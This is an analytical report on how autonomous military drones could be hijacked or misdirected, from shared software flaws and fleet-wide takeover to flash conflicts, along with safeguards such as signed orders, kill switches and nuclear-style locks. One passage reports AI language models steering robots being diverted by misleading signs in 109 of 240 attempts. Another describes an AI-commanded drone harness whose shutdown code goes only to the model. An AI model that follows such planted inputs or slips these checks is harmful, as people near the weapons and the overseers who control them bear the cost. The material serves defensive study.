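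The argument is weaker for a group that wants scale. Buying and converting hundreds of drones takes money, space and people, any of which can expose the group. An army's drones are already armed and in place, and an intruder who broke into the platform that controls them might be able to take over many at once. No armed group has publicly shown that it can do this. In the closest case in Anthropic's report, hackers apparently affiliated with the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into an energy company and claimed that they could remotely control the electric-vehicle chargers in its customers' homes. The claim may be false, and chargers are far less protected than weapons should be, but an attack on drones could take the same route, through the organization that runs them.

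Most armed groups want credit for their attacks, so deniability matters less to them than to a group that works for a state. Such a group could use a captured or diverted weapon to make its sponsor's enemy look responsible, and the sponsor could supply the skills the group lacks.

Some groups may also want to turn a government's own weapons against it. Hitting a barracks with any drone shows that a group is dangerous, but using one of the army's own drones also makes soldiers distrust their equipment. If the army then grounds every drone of that type, as Vignard expects, a single strike will have done more harm than the explosion alone. The group would not need to attack on a large scale, and with help from an insider like the Venezuelan police pilot, it could avoid most of the technical work.

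Remote takeover is therefore a minor route for armed groups today. Hijacking as a whole is harder to dismiss, because it also includes reusing captured weapons and misusing authorised access, which take much less technical skill. AI could also make breaking into somebody else's weapon more attractive relative to building one. It helps with the programming in both cases, but a builder still has to obtain parts and explosives and carry out test flights.

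Home-built drones also give hijackers new targets. A group that assembles drones from hobby parts may not protect their communication links or check their software, so its enemies or rivals may find them easier to take over than an army's drones.

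## Could one attack turn a whole fleet against its owner?

Taking over a single drone usually gains an attacker little. Much of the fear about hijacked autonomous weapons concerns one attack that takes control of hundreds of them, because they all run the same software, and turns them on the army that launched them. Nobody is known to have done this. The argument that it could happen has five premises, and all of them have to hold:

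1. The weapons share a flaw.
2. An attacker can reach it.
3. The attacker can use it to redirect the weapons, not merely disable them.
4. Nobody stops them in time.
5. The harm exceeds what the attacker could have done by other means.

Most of the basic analysis comes from two papers. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre examined how autonomous weapons might fail and what the consequences would be. He wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, after leading the team that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. The Nation (2024) calls him an early enthusiast of robot swarms, so he had no obvious bias against the technology. Vignard's 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) examined what cyberattacks could do to the same weapons. It quotes Scharre and shares much of his reasoning,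 so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

### What a shared flaw does to the odds

Suppose an army owns 1,000 drones, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the enemy can exploit. If the flaws arise independently, the army should expect to lose about 10 drones. If every drone runs the same code, the expected loss is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that no drone has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

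| | Independent flaws | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 drones | 10 drones |
| Chance of losing none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1% |

The expected loss is a poor guide because harm isn't proportional to the number of drones hijacked. Suppose the army's air defences can shoot down 50 hijacked drones. If the drones' flaws are independent, the enemy practically never controls more than 50, so none get through, but if the drones share a flaw, 950 get through in one case out of a hundred.

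If an enemy needs a month to find each flaw, and each flaw affects only one drone, ten months' work lets it hijack ten drones. If 1,000 drones share a flaw, one month's work lets it hijack them all, so a shared flaw justifies a much larger effort to find it. A shared flaw also lets the owner protect every drone with a single repair, but only if the owner finds it first.

The 1% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. If it were the chance per year, the chance over twenty years of service would be 18%. Expert guesses about such rare events can be badly wrong. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, but Scharre recalls that estimates within the agency of the chance of losing one ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers.

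The possible damage also depends on how many drones are in operation. Scharre asks armed forces to consider the combined damage that weapons of one type could do if all those in operation failed at once. Drones in storage can't attack anyone, and an army that owns 1,000 may have only a few dozen in the air.

### The same flaw in every weapon

An accident gives the clearest evidence that identical weapons can fail together. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the aircraft's first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. Scharre writes that testing had not revealed the problem and that the failure was nearly catastrophic.

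Engineers cannot remove every such flaw from a large program. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has cut to 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases. Even at the lower rates, the 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be useless to an attacker, but one might be enough. Vignard gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years. A flaw in an autonomous weapon might go undiscovered even longer, because operators interact with the weapon less.

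People are less likely to fail in unison. Scharre accepts that soldiers make terrible mistakes, but thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same one.

Shared flaws are the best-supported part of the argument that one attack could turn a whole fleet, but weapons of the same model often differ slightly. Units install updates at different times and load different mission files, so a flaw that is exploitable in one batch may be harmless in another. Buying varied software would spread the risk further but require more testing. These differences reduce the number of weapons exposed, though a single batch can still contain hundreds.

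### Reaching it in all of them at once

An attacker who knows of a flaw in every drone may still be unable to exploit it in all of them at once. A printed pattern that fools a target recogniser works only on drones that can see it, and a false radio signal affects only receivers in range. To turn a whole fleet, the attacker must either gain access to something all the weapons depend on, such as their update system or control platform, or plant code in advance. Vignard describes an attack already inside the weapon, "lying in wait" until someone triggers it without warning.

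A capable state can reach machinery that is isolated from the internet. Stuxnet wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, although the plant's control computers were not connected to the internet. The program probably arrived on USB sticks. Scharre argues that weapons without a command link can also pick up hostile code, during maintenance. He thinks that choosing full autonomy out of a fear of hacking "would be a strange choice", since an intrusion would become somewhat less likely but its consequences far worse.

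More attackers can now attempt intrusions of some kind. *Securing Cyberspace for Peace* (Mraz, 2026), a UNIDIR review of cyberthreats in 2025, reports that criminals sell or rent advanced tools to people with little skill, and that states have used criminals and their methods. However, its main examples are attacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and aid organisations. Someone who can lock a hospital's files with rented software is still far from being able to compromise an army's update system, which should be on a closed network and protected by signing keys.

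The official tests and the NGC2 memo described earlier suggest that military networks are less secure than they should be. This makes access plausible for a patient state or one with an insider, but not for most other attackers.

Vignard also worries about weapons that stay out of contact for long periods, because an enemy has more time to find and exploit a flaw unnoticed. This applies most to undersea vehicles and other machines on long patrols. A small attack drone flies for only minutes or hours, so an attacker would have to do nearly all the work before launch.

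### Redirecting is harder than disabling

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Causing a crash like that is simpler than redirecting weapons because it requires no knowledge of what each computer is for. To redirect a fleet, an attacker has to understand how the mission software handles targets and boundaries, then make a change that survives testing and works in every drone despite their different orders. The F-22 failure was more like the CrowdStrike crash, since it shut the computers down without giving the aircraft new instructions.

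The best evidence that an attacker can take control of vehicles comes from cars. In 2015 two security researchers showed they could remotely take over the transmission, steering and brakes of certain models while the cars were on the road. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But the researchers had studied their target at length, and in their best-known demonstration they controlled one car. Stuxnet also made physical equipment malfunction, but its makers had tailored it to a particular plant.

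An autonomous weapon would be easier to redirect than a soldier in one respect, because it lacks the wider understanding that leads a soldier to question a suspicious order. Scharre points out that troops who heard a radio order to attack their own side would probably dismiss it as a clumsy trick, and that an officer who received the coordinates of his own base would suspect an error. The software would not detect either problem unless its designers built in a check.

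An attacker may not need to break in, because weapons with the same software all behave in the same predictable way. An attacker who learned what made one drone mistake a friendly truck for a hostile one could try to recreate those conditions elsewhere. This would probably misdirect only a few weapons at a time, in places where the attacker could set up the conditions, but each success would show that the method was likely to work on the rest.

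### How much damage before people regain control

Scharre's central idea is "damage potential", the damage a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. It depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. He adds up this potential across every weapon with the same fault.

To show what autonomy changes, he imagines the same faulty recogniser in four weapons designed to destroy radars. The HARM, a missile that an operator fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit one wrong object near its intended target. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, though it too can strike only once. If either weapon hits the wrong target, the operator can stop launching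 more, but may be unable to recall Harpys already in the air.

The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One needs an operator's approval before each shot, so the operator can refuse further shots after the first mistake. The other needs no approval and could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps across thousands of miles. Most of today's small attack drones, like the Harpy, can strike only once, but a thousand of them together could still do great damage.

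Accidents show both the value and the limits of human supervision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, nine days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing everyone aboard. Firing at the Tornado required human approval, which was given because the system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile. The F/A-18 was shot down because of a false missile track and because the crew did not realise that making the system ready would cause it to fire. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign. People failed to prevent either shootdown, but they then stopped the system from shooting down more friendly aircraft. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more.

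This reasoning fits accidents better than attacks. A fault usually appears in one weapon first, which warns the crews of the others. An attacker who controls the timing can make every weapon turn on its owner at once, so the first and last wrong strikes come minutes apart and stopping the next launch doesn't help.

The risk also depends on what the weapons do when they lose contact, because a hijacker could cut the link at the moment of attack. Scharre distinguishes three settings. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets that it finds. But these settings are part of the weapons' software, so an attacker who had corrupted that software might be able to change them.

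The strongest reply is that no sensible army would field a large fleet it couldn't stop. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* argues that the danger of friendly fire at machine speed gives armed forces their own reason to keep people in the decision. That reason is real, but competition also pushes them to hand decisions to machines. In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Scharre quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, as asking how the United States would respond if competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

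### Would it be worse than the alternatives?

A government able to break into an enemy's weapons network could read the enemy's plans for years, or disable its drones on the morning of a battle, instead of turning them against their owner. Turning them would reveal the access, and the owner would then close it. The attack might still be worthwhile for the surprise, or because nobody could immediately prove who had done it. Vignard expects it would cause a debilitating loss of trust in autonomous systems as well as physical damage.

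Armed groups have the most to gain from hijacking a fleet, because a thousand drones would do more damage than they could by any other means. But they are also the least able to carry out the attack, since the RUSI and Lowy papers doubted that such groups could even build sophisticated autonomous weapons, and defeating an army's protections would be harder.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American consultant on drones and terrorism, has made the boldest case for how much harm a large swarm could do. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force, begins with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film in which tiny drones use facial recognition to hunt people. He compares swarms with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in three respects:

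- **Degree of harm.** A swarm can pass any threshold if it is big enough. He gives the example of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles.
- **Morality.** Weapons of mass destruction tend to kill civilians indiscriminately. He thinks that swarms which choose their own targets share this fault, because their software cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, while swarms under human control do not.
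- **How they kill.** Swarms have nothing like radiation or disease. They use ordinary explosives and bullets.

Kallenborn concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that other swarms are not. He expects very large swarms to need full autonomy, because a swarm of tens of thousands could not feasibly have an operator for every attack drone. In *In Defense of ‘WMD’* (Kallenborn, 2020), he adds that an error can spread through a swarm. For example, one drone might mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and tell the others that they are permitted targets. A Byzantine member could cause the same error deliberately.

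That article uses a rough threshold of 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as a hand grenade, and calls for modelling to find a less arbitrary figure. Together the drones would carry about 180 kilograms of explosive, less than half the amount in one 2,000-pound bomb. The harm would come from delivering each small charge to a person, so it depends on how well the drones find people. Kallenborn's two claims are compatible, because software can be good at finding people and still be bad at telling soldiers from civilians. But his moral argument depends on how well recognition software worked in 2020, and it becomes weaker as the software improves.

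He also raises many of the objections himself. Swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction, and bad weather and short battery life limit them. Defenders can use nets, guns, jammers and microwaves, and one count found 537 anti-drone systems on the market. He thinks nuclear weapons would remain better deterrents, and he lists loss of control and cyberattack among the reasons armies might decide against full autonomy. His later chapter, *Swarming Drones* (Kallenborn), still calls swarms weapons of mass destruction, though it notes that they are vulnerable to attacks on their information. It credits Israel with the first use of a swarm in combat, in May 2021.

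The law blog article *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reaches much the same view because swarms could grow to thousands of drones. It cites a 1977 UN resolution that defines weapons of mass destruction to include future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or to chemical and biological weapons. Swarms meet that definition only when compared with the less destructive weapons it covers. The label would have legal consequences, because treaties already ban weapons of mass destruction from orbit and the seabed.

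Scharre is the best-known critic of this scenario. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) introduces an article in which he called the film good propaganda but a failure as an argument. According to Mind Matters (2018), he accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny killer drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works, that governments can't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. In a comment published by DSIAC, a US defence information centre, he predicted larger and more autonomous drone attacks by armed groups but doubted they would be large enough to deserve the name.

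These objections apply strongly to terrorists who build or steal a swarm, but less to hijackers, because the victim has already bought, armed and launched the drones. The owner's defenders may also hesitate to shoot at aircraft they think are their own.

### Provoking a war between machines

An attacker might cause a disaster without controlling a whole fleet. Vignard warns of a "flash conflict", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can intervene. It could happen by accident, or someone could trigger it deliberately with a cyberattack.

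The name comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes as trading programs reacted to a large sale and to one another. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, so part of the crash may have been provoked, though researchers dispute the cause. In Vignard's other example, a harmless one, two online booksellers let software set their prices, and it raised the price of a biology textbook from less than $40 to more than $23 million before anyone noticed. In both cases each program followed its designers' instructions.

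Stock exchanges now have automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre stresses that war has no referee who could stop the fighting in the same way. A hijacker would need only a few weapons, or a convincing false attack, to trigger the automated defences on both sides, which would then escalate the conflict by reacting to each other.

This route works only if both sides have let machines return fire without approval. At least 30 countries had air defences with such a mode in 2016, but they used it to protect bases, ships and vehicles where people on the spot could switch it off. People have also caught false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer's report of five American nuclear missiles was a malfunction, partly because a real attack would have involved far more. Scharre cites a Chatham House report that counted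 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when nuclear weapons were nearly used.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre suggested that war at a pace beyond human control might be several decades away, and noted that most drones in Ukraine were remotely controlled and did not cooperate with each other. Given the tests and small combat swarms already described, his timetable now looks slow for the technology, but no war has yet had large forces of swarms on both sides.

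### How the assessments compare

| Assessment | Threat assessed | Evidence used | Judgement | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre, 2016 | Many autonomous weapons failing together, by accident or attack | Accidents in weapons, aviation, nuclear power and finance | Failures may be rare but are inevitable over time, and could be catastrophic | Keep a person in the decision where possible and agree international norms |
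| Vignard, 2017 | Cyberattacks on autonomous weapons, including a flaw in a whole class | Expert meeting, US test findings, civilian examples, imagined scenarios | No system is completely secure, and the stakes rise with autonomy | Bring more computer expertise into weapons talks and consider cyber risks there |
| Kallenborn, 2020 | Mass killing by armed, fully autonomous swarms | Demonstrations, definitions of weapons of mass destruction, small attacks | Such swarms are weapons of mass destruction but poor deterrents | Consider the kind of arms control that covers chemical and nuclear weapons |
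| Scharre for DSIAC, around 2018 | Drone attacks by armed groups | Recent attacks in Syria and the Red Sea | Attacks will grow, but probably not to mass destruction | None stated |
| Mraz, 2026 | Cyberattacks on civilian and government systems | Public reports, experts and a 2024 conference | Threats are growing faster than rules and enforcement | Build resilience and cooperate across borders |

Part of the disagreement is about institutions. In his reply to the makers of *Slaughterbots* (CNAS, 2018), Scharre observes that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because they disagree about how governments and armies will react. An optimist expects armies to notice the danger and keep control. Scharre is less optimistic about safety than about terrorism. He praises the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has never lost a submarine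 it certified, but thinks applying such standards to every autonomous weapon in every country would be effectively impossible.

Scharre and Kallenborn also differ over whether people can remain in charge. Scharre's main remedy is to have a person approve each target, or at least be able to halt the weapon. If Kallenborn is right that nobody can supervise tens of thousands of drones one by one, this remedy fails for the swarms that could do the most damage. An army could limit how many drones it launches under one system, but it would then lose much of the advantage of numbers.

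The argument relies heavily on hypothetical scenarios. The F-22s shared a flaw, Stuxnet reached isolated machines, the cars were controlled remotely, and people stopped the failing Patriots only after they had killed. No single case combines all of these elements. Vignard presents the weapon that turns on its owner as a hypothetical, and Scharre wrote when, by his account, autonomous weapons generally did not exist. Mraz's evidence is recent, but most of it concerns other targets.

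Small differences in judgement about each step therefore lead to very different conclusions. Suppose the weapons must share a flaw and three further steps must follow. If each of the four has a 50% chance once the one before it has happened, the attack has about a 6% chance of succeeding. If each has a 10% chance, the attack's chance falls to 1 in 10,000. These figures are only illustrations, and Scharre and Vignard don't offer an estimate.

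A realistic test would reduce the uncertainty more than another scenario could. Testers would try to break into the update system of a fielded drone, redirect a group of drones simultaneously on a closed test range, and measure how long the crews took to notice and stop them. Official testers have already broken into individual weapon systems, but nobody has publicly demonstrated the remaining steps.

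## Safeguards in command and control

Armies are fielding these weapons before anyone has run such a test, so they have to choose safeguards on incomplete evidence. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, draws three aims for safeguards from how states guard nuclear weapons. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force one compromised part can reach. Soundness of command means that someone else checks the order itself, either a second person who must consent to it or a subordinate who can refuse it. Torges expects commanders to accept integrity and containment, which protect their control, but to resist checks on soundness, which constrain them.

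All three aims concern orders, but a drone with a genuine order can still attack the wrong thing because of a false position or a disguised target. It therefore also needs checks on its inputs.

### Signed orders and second signatures

The tags described earlier protect single messages. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) extends the idea to a whole mission, for civilian robots whose plans come from an AI language model. The operator signs a file that lists the robot, the actions it may take, the objects it may handle, the area, the time window and the required level of approval. A separate program with fixed rules checks every action the model proposes against that file. It also tracks where each piece of information came from. A hospital robot may use a notice on a wall as an observation, but the notice can't change the signed destination.

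In 240 attempts to divert two AI models, the models complied 109 times, and the program rejected all 109 resulting actions. That is encouraging for defence against attacks that use misleading signs. But a fixed rule will always reject what it was written to reject, and the researchers have not yet connected the program to a robot or a full simulator. They also point out that a signature doesn't help if the signed mission is too broad. If the order permits an attack on any vehicle within ten kilometres, a hijacker could direct the weapon at any of those vehicles without violating the order.

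Signed orders stop an outsider who has no key, but not a dishonest operator or a thief with the operator's login. For this reason, Torges wants more than one person to approve the riskiest orders, as do Chepuri and Srivastava. A second signature doesn't help if both people rely on the same false information, and requiring it keeps the drones on the ground if one of the two is dead or out of contact. A reasonable compromise is to require one signature to act within a mission and two to widen it.

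### Limits fixed before launch

Before launch, a commander can restrict a weapon to an area, a period and a list of target types. A drone with a range of 20 kilometres could strike anywhere in a circle of about 1,257 square kilometres. Restricting it to a box two kilometres on each side reduces that to four square kilometres, or 0.3% of the original area. Someone who misuses a login or manipulates the drone's camera input can then do harm only inside the box, unless they can also change the limits.

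*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that if a weapon has built-in constraints that prevent or limit its use for attack, the logic behind them must withstand deception by the weapon's own operator as well as by an enemy. An operator's login should therefore not be enough to move the boundary within which the weapon may operate. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes software that follows a similar principle for drones commanded by an AI model. Each uploaded mission is checked against the software's own boundary, in addition to any boundary in the autopilot, and no confirmation code can override the result.

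Each limit depends on a different input. An attacker can shift the box by giving the drone a false position, and can defeat the target list by deceiving the recogniser. The time limit needs only an onboard clock, so it is the hardest to defeat from outside, provided the drone doesn't reset that clock from satellite signals.

None of these limits protects a civilian inside the permitted area whom the software mistakes for a target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut, Ukraine, about two years ago. People selected the area and AI identified the targets within it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. When a swarm is used this way, how well an area limit protects civilians depends on how well the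 commander knows who is there.

### When the link fails

A drone with a command link needs a rule for what to do when it loses the link. An enemy with a jammer can choose when that rule takes effect, so designers should pick one whose result they could tolerate at the worst moment. A drone that lands may fall into enemy hands, one that flies home by satellite navigation can be diverted by false position signals, and one that carries on does so without supervision.

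For small attack drones, the least bad rule is probably Scharre's "fail-safe" setting, which allows attacks only on targets already approved. A drone without an approved target would fly to a place, chosen before launch, where a crash would hurt nobody. Some missions would fail as a result, and under heavy jamming most might. Commanders will then be tempted to let the drones choose their own targets.

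### The shutdown dilemma

When Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it took American-supplied equipment for three Iraqi army divisions. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed building such weapons so that they can be disabled remotely, as stolen phones can. The case is stronger for autonomous weapons, because a drone with a fault or a false position reading keeps going, while a tank without a crew stays where it is. Missile ranges already fit test missiles with a device that destroys them on command if they stray.

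Zittrain acknowledged that a kill switch might not work when needed. He worried more that it might work when it shouldn't, for example because an enemy had hacked it. If an army can stop 1,000 drones with one message, that message becomes one of the most valuable things an enemy could steal. Cryptography makes the message hard to forge, so the enemy will go after the key, the control station or the person who holds the key. An enemy who sent the message would usually not be hijacking the drones, because they would fall out of the sky rather than attack a new target, but the army could still lose a battle as a result.

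Designers can limit the damage from a stolen command, without removing the command, by separating the order to stop attacking from the order to stop flying. An enemy who steals the order to stop attacking ruins a mission, but the drones still come home. The order to stop flying needs stronger protection because it destroys the drones. The software in *Agentic Harness* requires a one-time confirmation code before cutting a drone's motors in the air, but it sends that code to the AI model that made the request, and no person sees it. This may catch a mistake by the model, but it won't stop someone who controls the model.

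Designers can also give each group of drones its own shutdown key. If 1,000 drones are split into 50 equal groups, someone who steals one key can shut down only 2% of them. But if a fault affects the whole force, the owner has to send 50 different commands to shut it down while the drones are attacking.

Zittrain's alternative is a weapon that stops working after a set date unless it receives a signed renewal, for example from a satellite. The owner can then disable a stolen weapon by not renewing it. There is no shutdown command to steal, though an enemy can try to block the renewals. Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* raised the related problem that phone kill switches rely on mobile networks and internet connections, which are rare on battlefields.

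Most reader comments on Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), a blog post about the proposal, were hostile. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but some of the objections are sound. One reader asked what would power the clock in a missile that sits switched off in a bunker for twenty years. The same reader objected to a lock that uses satellite navigation to confine a weapon to one country. If the lock disables the weapon whenever it loses the signal, an enemy with a cheap jammer can disable it, but if the weapon stays usable without a signal, a thief with a jammer can use it anywhere.

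Expiring permissions suit small attack drones better than the tanks and missiles Zittrain had in mind. Just before launch, a drone that flies for 30 minutes could receive a 40-minute permission by cable, and it would need no renewal in the air. Anyone who captured it the next day would have to defeat the lock before using it. But nobody could stop the drone during those 40 minutes. Long-range drones, like those that strayed over the Baltic states, fly for hours near countries that aren't at war. That is too long to have no way of stopping them, so a recall command is probably worth the risk.

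Someone also has to control the switch, and Zittrain considered the army that receives the weapons, the government that supplies them and even the UN Security Council. He expected many buyers to go elsewhere if the supplier kept control. The Pentagon's alarm that Anthropic might alter a model suggests he was right. He also worried that governments would supply more weapons if they believed they could switch them off later, which would leave everyone worse off if the switches proved easy to bypass.

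### When a person confirms the strike

Diplomats and campaigners mention human confirmation more than any other safeguard. It can stop a strike after an attacker has deceived the recogniser or corrupted its model, as long as the person confirming has information that the attacker hasn't touched.

If a recogniser proposes a wrong target once in 50 times, and an operator watching live video misses one in ten of those mistakes, wrong strikes fall to one in 500. The two error rates can be multiplied like this only when the recogniser and the operator fail for different reasons. Without the video, the rate of wrong strikes goes back to one in 50.

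People often defer to a machine even when they have their own information. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance.

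The participants could think for as long as they liked, so haste doesn't explain the result. But they were unsure of their own memory and had no other evidence, and the researchers did not design the task to resemble real military procedure. An operator with clear video should do better than the participants did, though one looking at a grainy picture through smoke is in a situation closer to theirs.

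Training may help people judge when to trust advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it a little over half as often as 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers see this as evidence of better-judged trust. But the cadets had scored 77% in the practice round, against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers.

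The cadets followed advice almost twice as often when the researchers described its source as thoroughly tested. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible in peacetime, but an enemy who corrupts the system benefits from that trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. Operators may therefore be least prepared for a corrupted recogniser after it has been right for months.

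The other difficulty is lack of time. If 20 drones reach an area together and each proposes a target within a minute, a single operator has three seconds for each. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study that found people rely more on machines under time pressure and another that found they rely less. Either way, three seconds is too short to compare a target with a second source.

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had 60 seconds to act, according to a Times article in the AI Incident Database. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed a combination of causes, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, and the Tornado's failure to broadcast the signal that would have identified it as friendly. Breaking Defense (2017) reports that a Patriot shot down the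 American F/A-18 even after the US Army introduced measures to put people firmly in control. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Distrusting an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode the system under stress. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet fighter after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology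 in very different ways. It recommends attention to training and procedures.

The evidence supports the claim that confirmation helps when the operator has an independent view, enough time and practice at refusing. Designers can provide the independent view by showing unprocessed video, preferably from a second drone, and asking for the operator's own judgement before revealing the system's label. Trainers can include false proposals in exercises so that operators get used to refusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision with a veto "collapses under realistic operational conditions", which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

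Giving operators time to think is harder, because armies buy these systems to save time. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match a cell that had more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If each of those 20 people had to stop and think, the army would lose some of the benefit it bought the system for.

### Independent sensors and varied code

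Most of the defences against false positions and disguised targets compare two sources of information that a single trick can't falsify at once. A swarm can check satellite positions against the measured distances between its members, as in the *SwarmRaft* simulations. Wang and colleagues propose a similar scheme. It requires radio contact, which jamming can cut.

A second sensor adds weight and cost to every drone. It also causes the unnecessary aborts described earlier, since two honest sensors sometimes disagree.

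Running different code on different drones, which Torges counts as part of containment, protects the fleet rather than the individual drone, but it brings the testing problems described earlier. If five suppliers each provided a version of the software, most flaws would affect only a fifth of the fleet, unless the suppliers had all used the same open-source library. However, an attacker who needs only a few drones could look for a flaw in any of the five versions. Armies can get some of the benefit more cheaply by giving every drone its own keys and installing each update on a small group first.

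### Making a captured drone useless

Tamper resistance is meant to keep anyone who captures the hardware from getting the keys, the mission file or the recogniser. The simplest form is to encrypt everything in storage and keep the decryption key only in memory that is erased when the power fails. The computer from Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so investigators could learn from its contents, and an enemy could have done the same.

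More ambitious designs destroy the parts. In 2013 DARPA announced a programme to develop electronics that would work normally until a trigger made them dissolve into their surroundings, according to an announcement that one of Schneier's readers reproduced. A false trigger would make a working drone useless, perhaps just before an attack. A drone that crashes with its battery intact may not erase itself, and a state laboratory with dozens of captured drones of the same model can ruin most of them while learning how to open the rest.

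Erasure also destroys evidence, since the log that could prove a drone was hijacked may be deleted along with the keys. A drone with a working link can transmit a copy of the log during flight, but one under radio silence has to either keep the log or protect its secrets.

### What nuclear locks can teach

Many American nuclear weapons carry coded locks known as permissive action links. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) used unclassified sources to infer how they probably work. Inside a tamper-resistant casing, the lock blocks something that every detonation depends on. The vital secret isn't stored in the lock, so nobody can learn how to arm the weapon by taking the lock apart. Different groups of weapons have different codes, and a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong attempts.

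President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. *When your security is too secure* traces the order to worries about the countries that hosted American weapons and about bases that Soviet-led forces might overrun. Generals took the order as an insult and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Bellovin writes that the locks won them over by letting them place weapons near the front without the risk that the Soviets would capture and use them.

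Some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and half the locks were still mechanical in 1981. American strategic missiles had a launch code of 00000000. Bellovin points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that this code belonged to a separate "use control system", not to the permissive action links, but the example still shows how a force can install a lock and leave it open. The Soviet Union declined an American offer of the lock technology in 1971, preferring to have the military, the KGB and a political officer watch one another.

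The most useful lesson for drones is to put the lock in a small, separate component that controls the release mechanism and opens only for a valid, unexpired permission. Such a lock can hold even when someone has corrupted the mission software. Using separate codes for separate groups and keeping the secret out of the weapon also carry over. The politics may carry over too, because commanders have a reason to want a lock that lets their units store drones near the front without fear of losing them to the enemy.

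Cheap drones are a harder case, partly because the locks have to work in huge numbers. If an army launches 10,000 drones a month and faulty locks or mislaid codes disable one in 200, it wastes 50 drones a month, and its soldiers will look for ways round the lock. Enemies also routinely capture drones, whereas the loss of one nuclear weapon would be a world crisis. A lock that disables the drone after wrong codes could even help an enemy who can send those codes by radio.

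Decisions are also faster with drones than with nuclear weapons. A drone operator may have seconds to decide. Leaders may have only minutes in some nuclear crises but days or weeks in others, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

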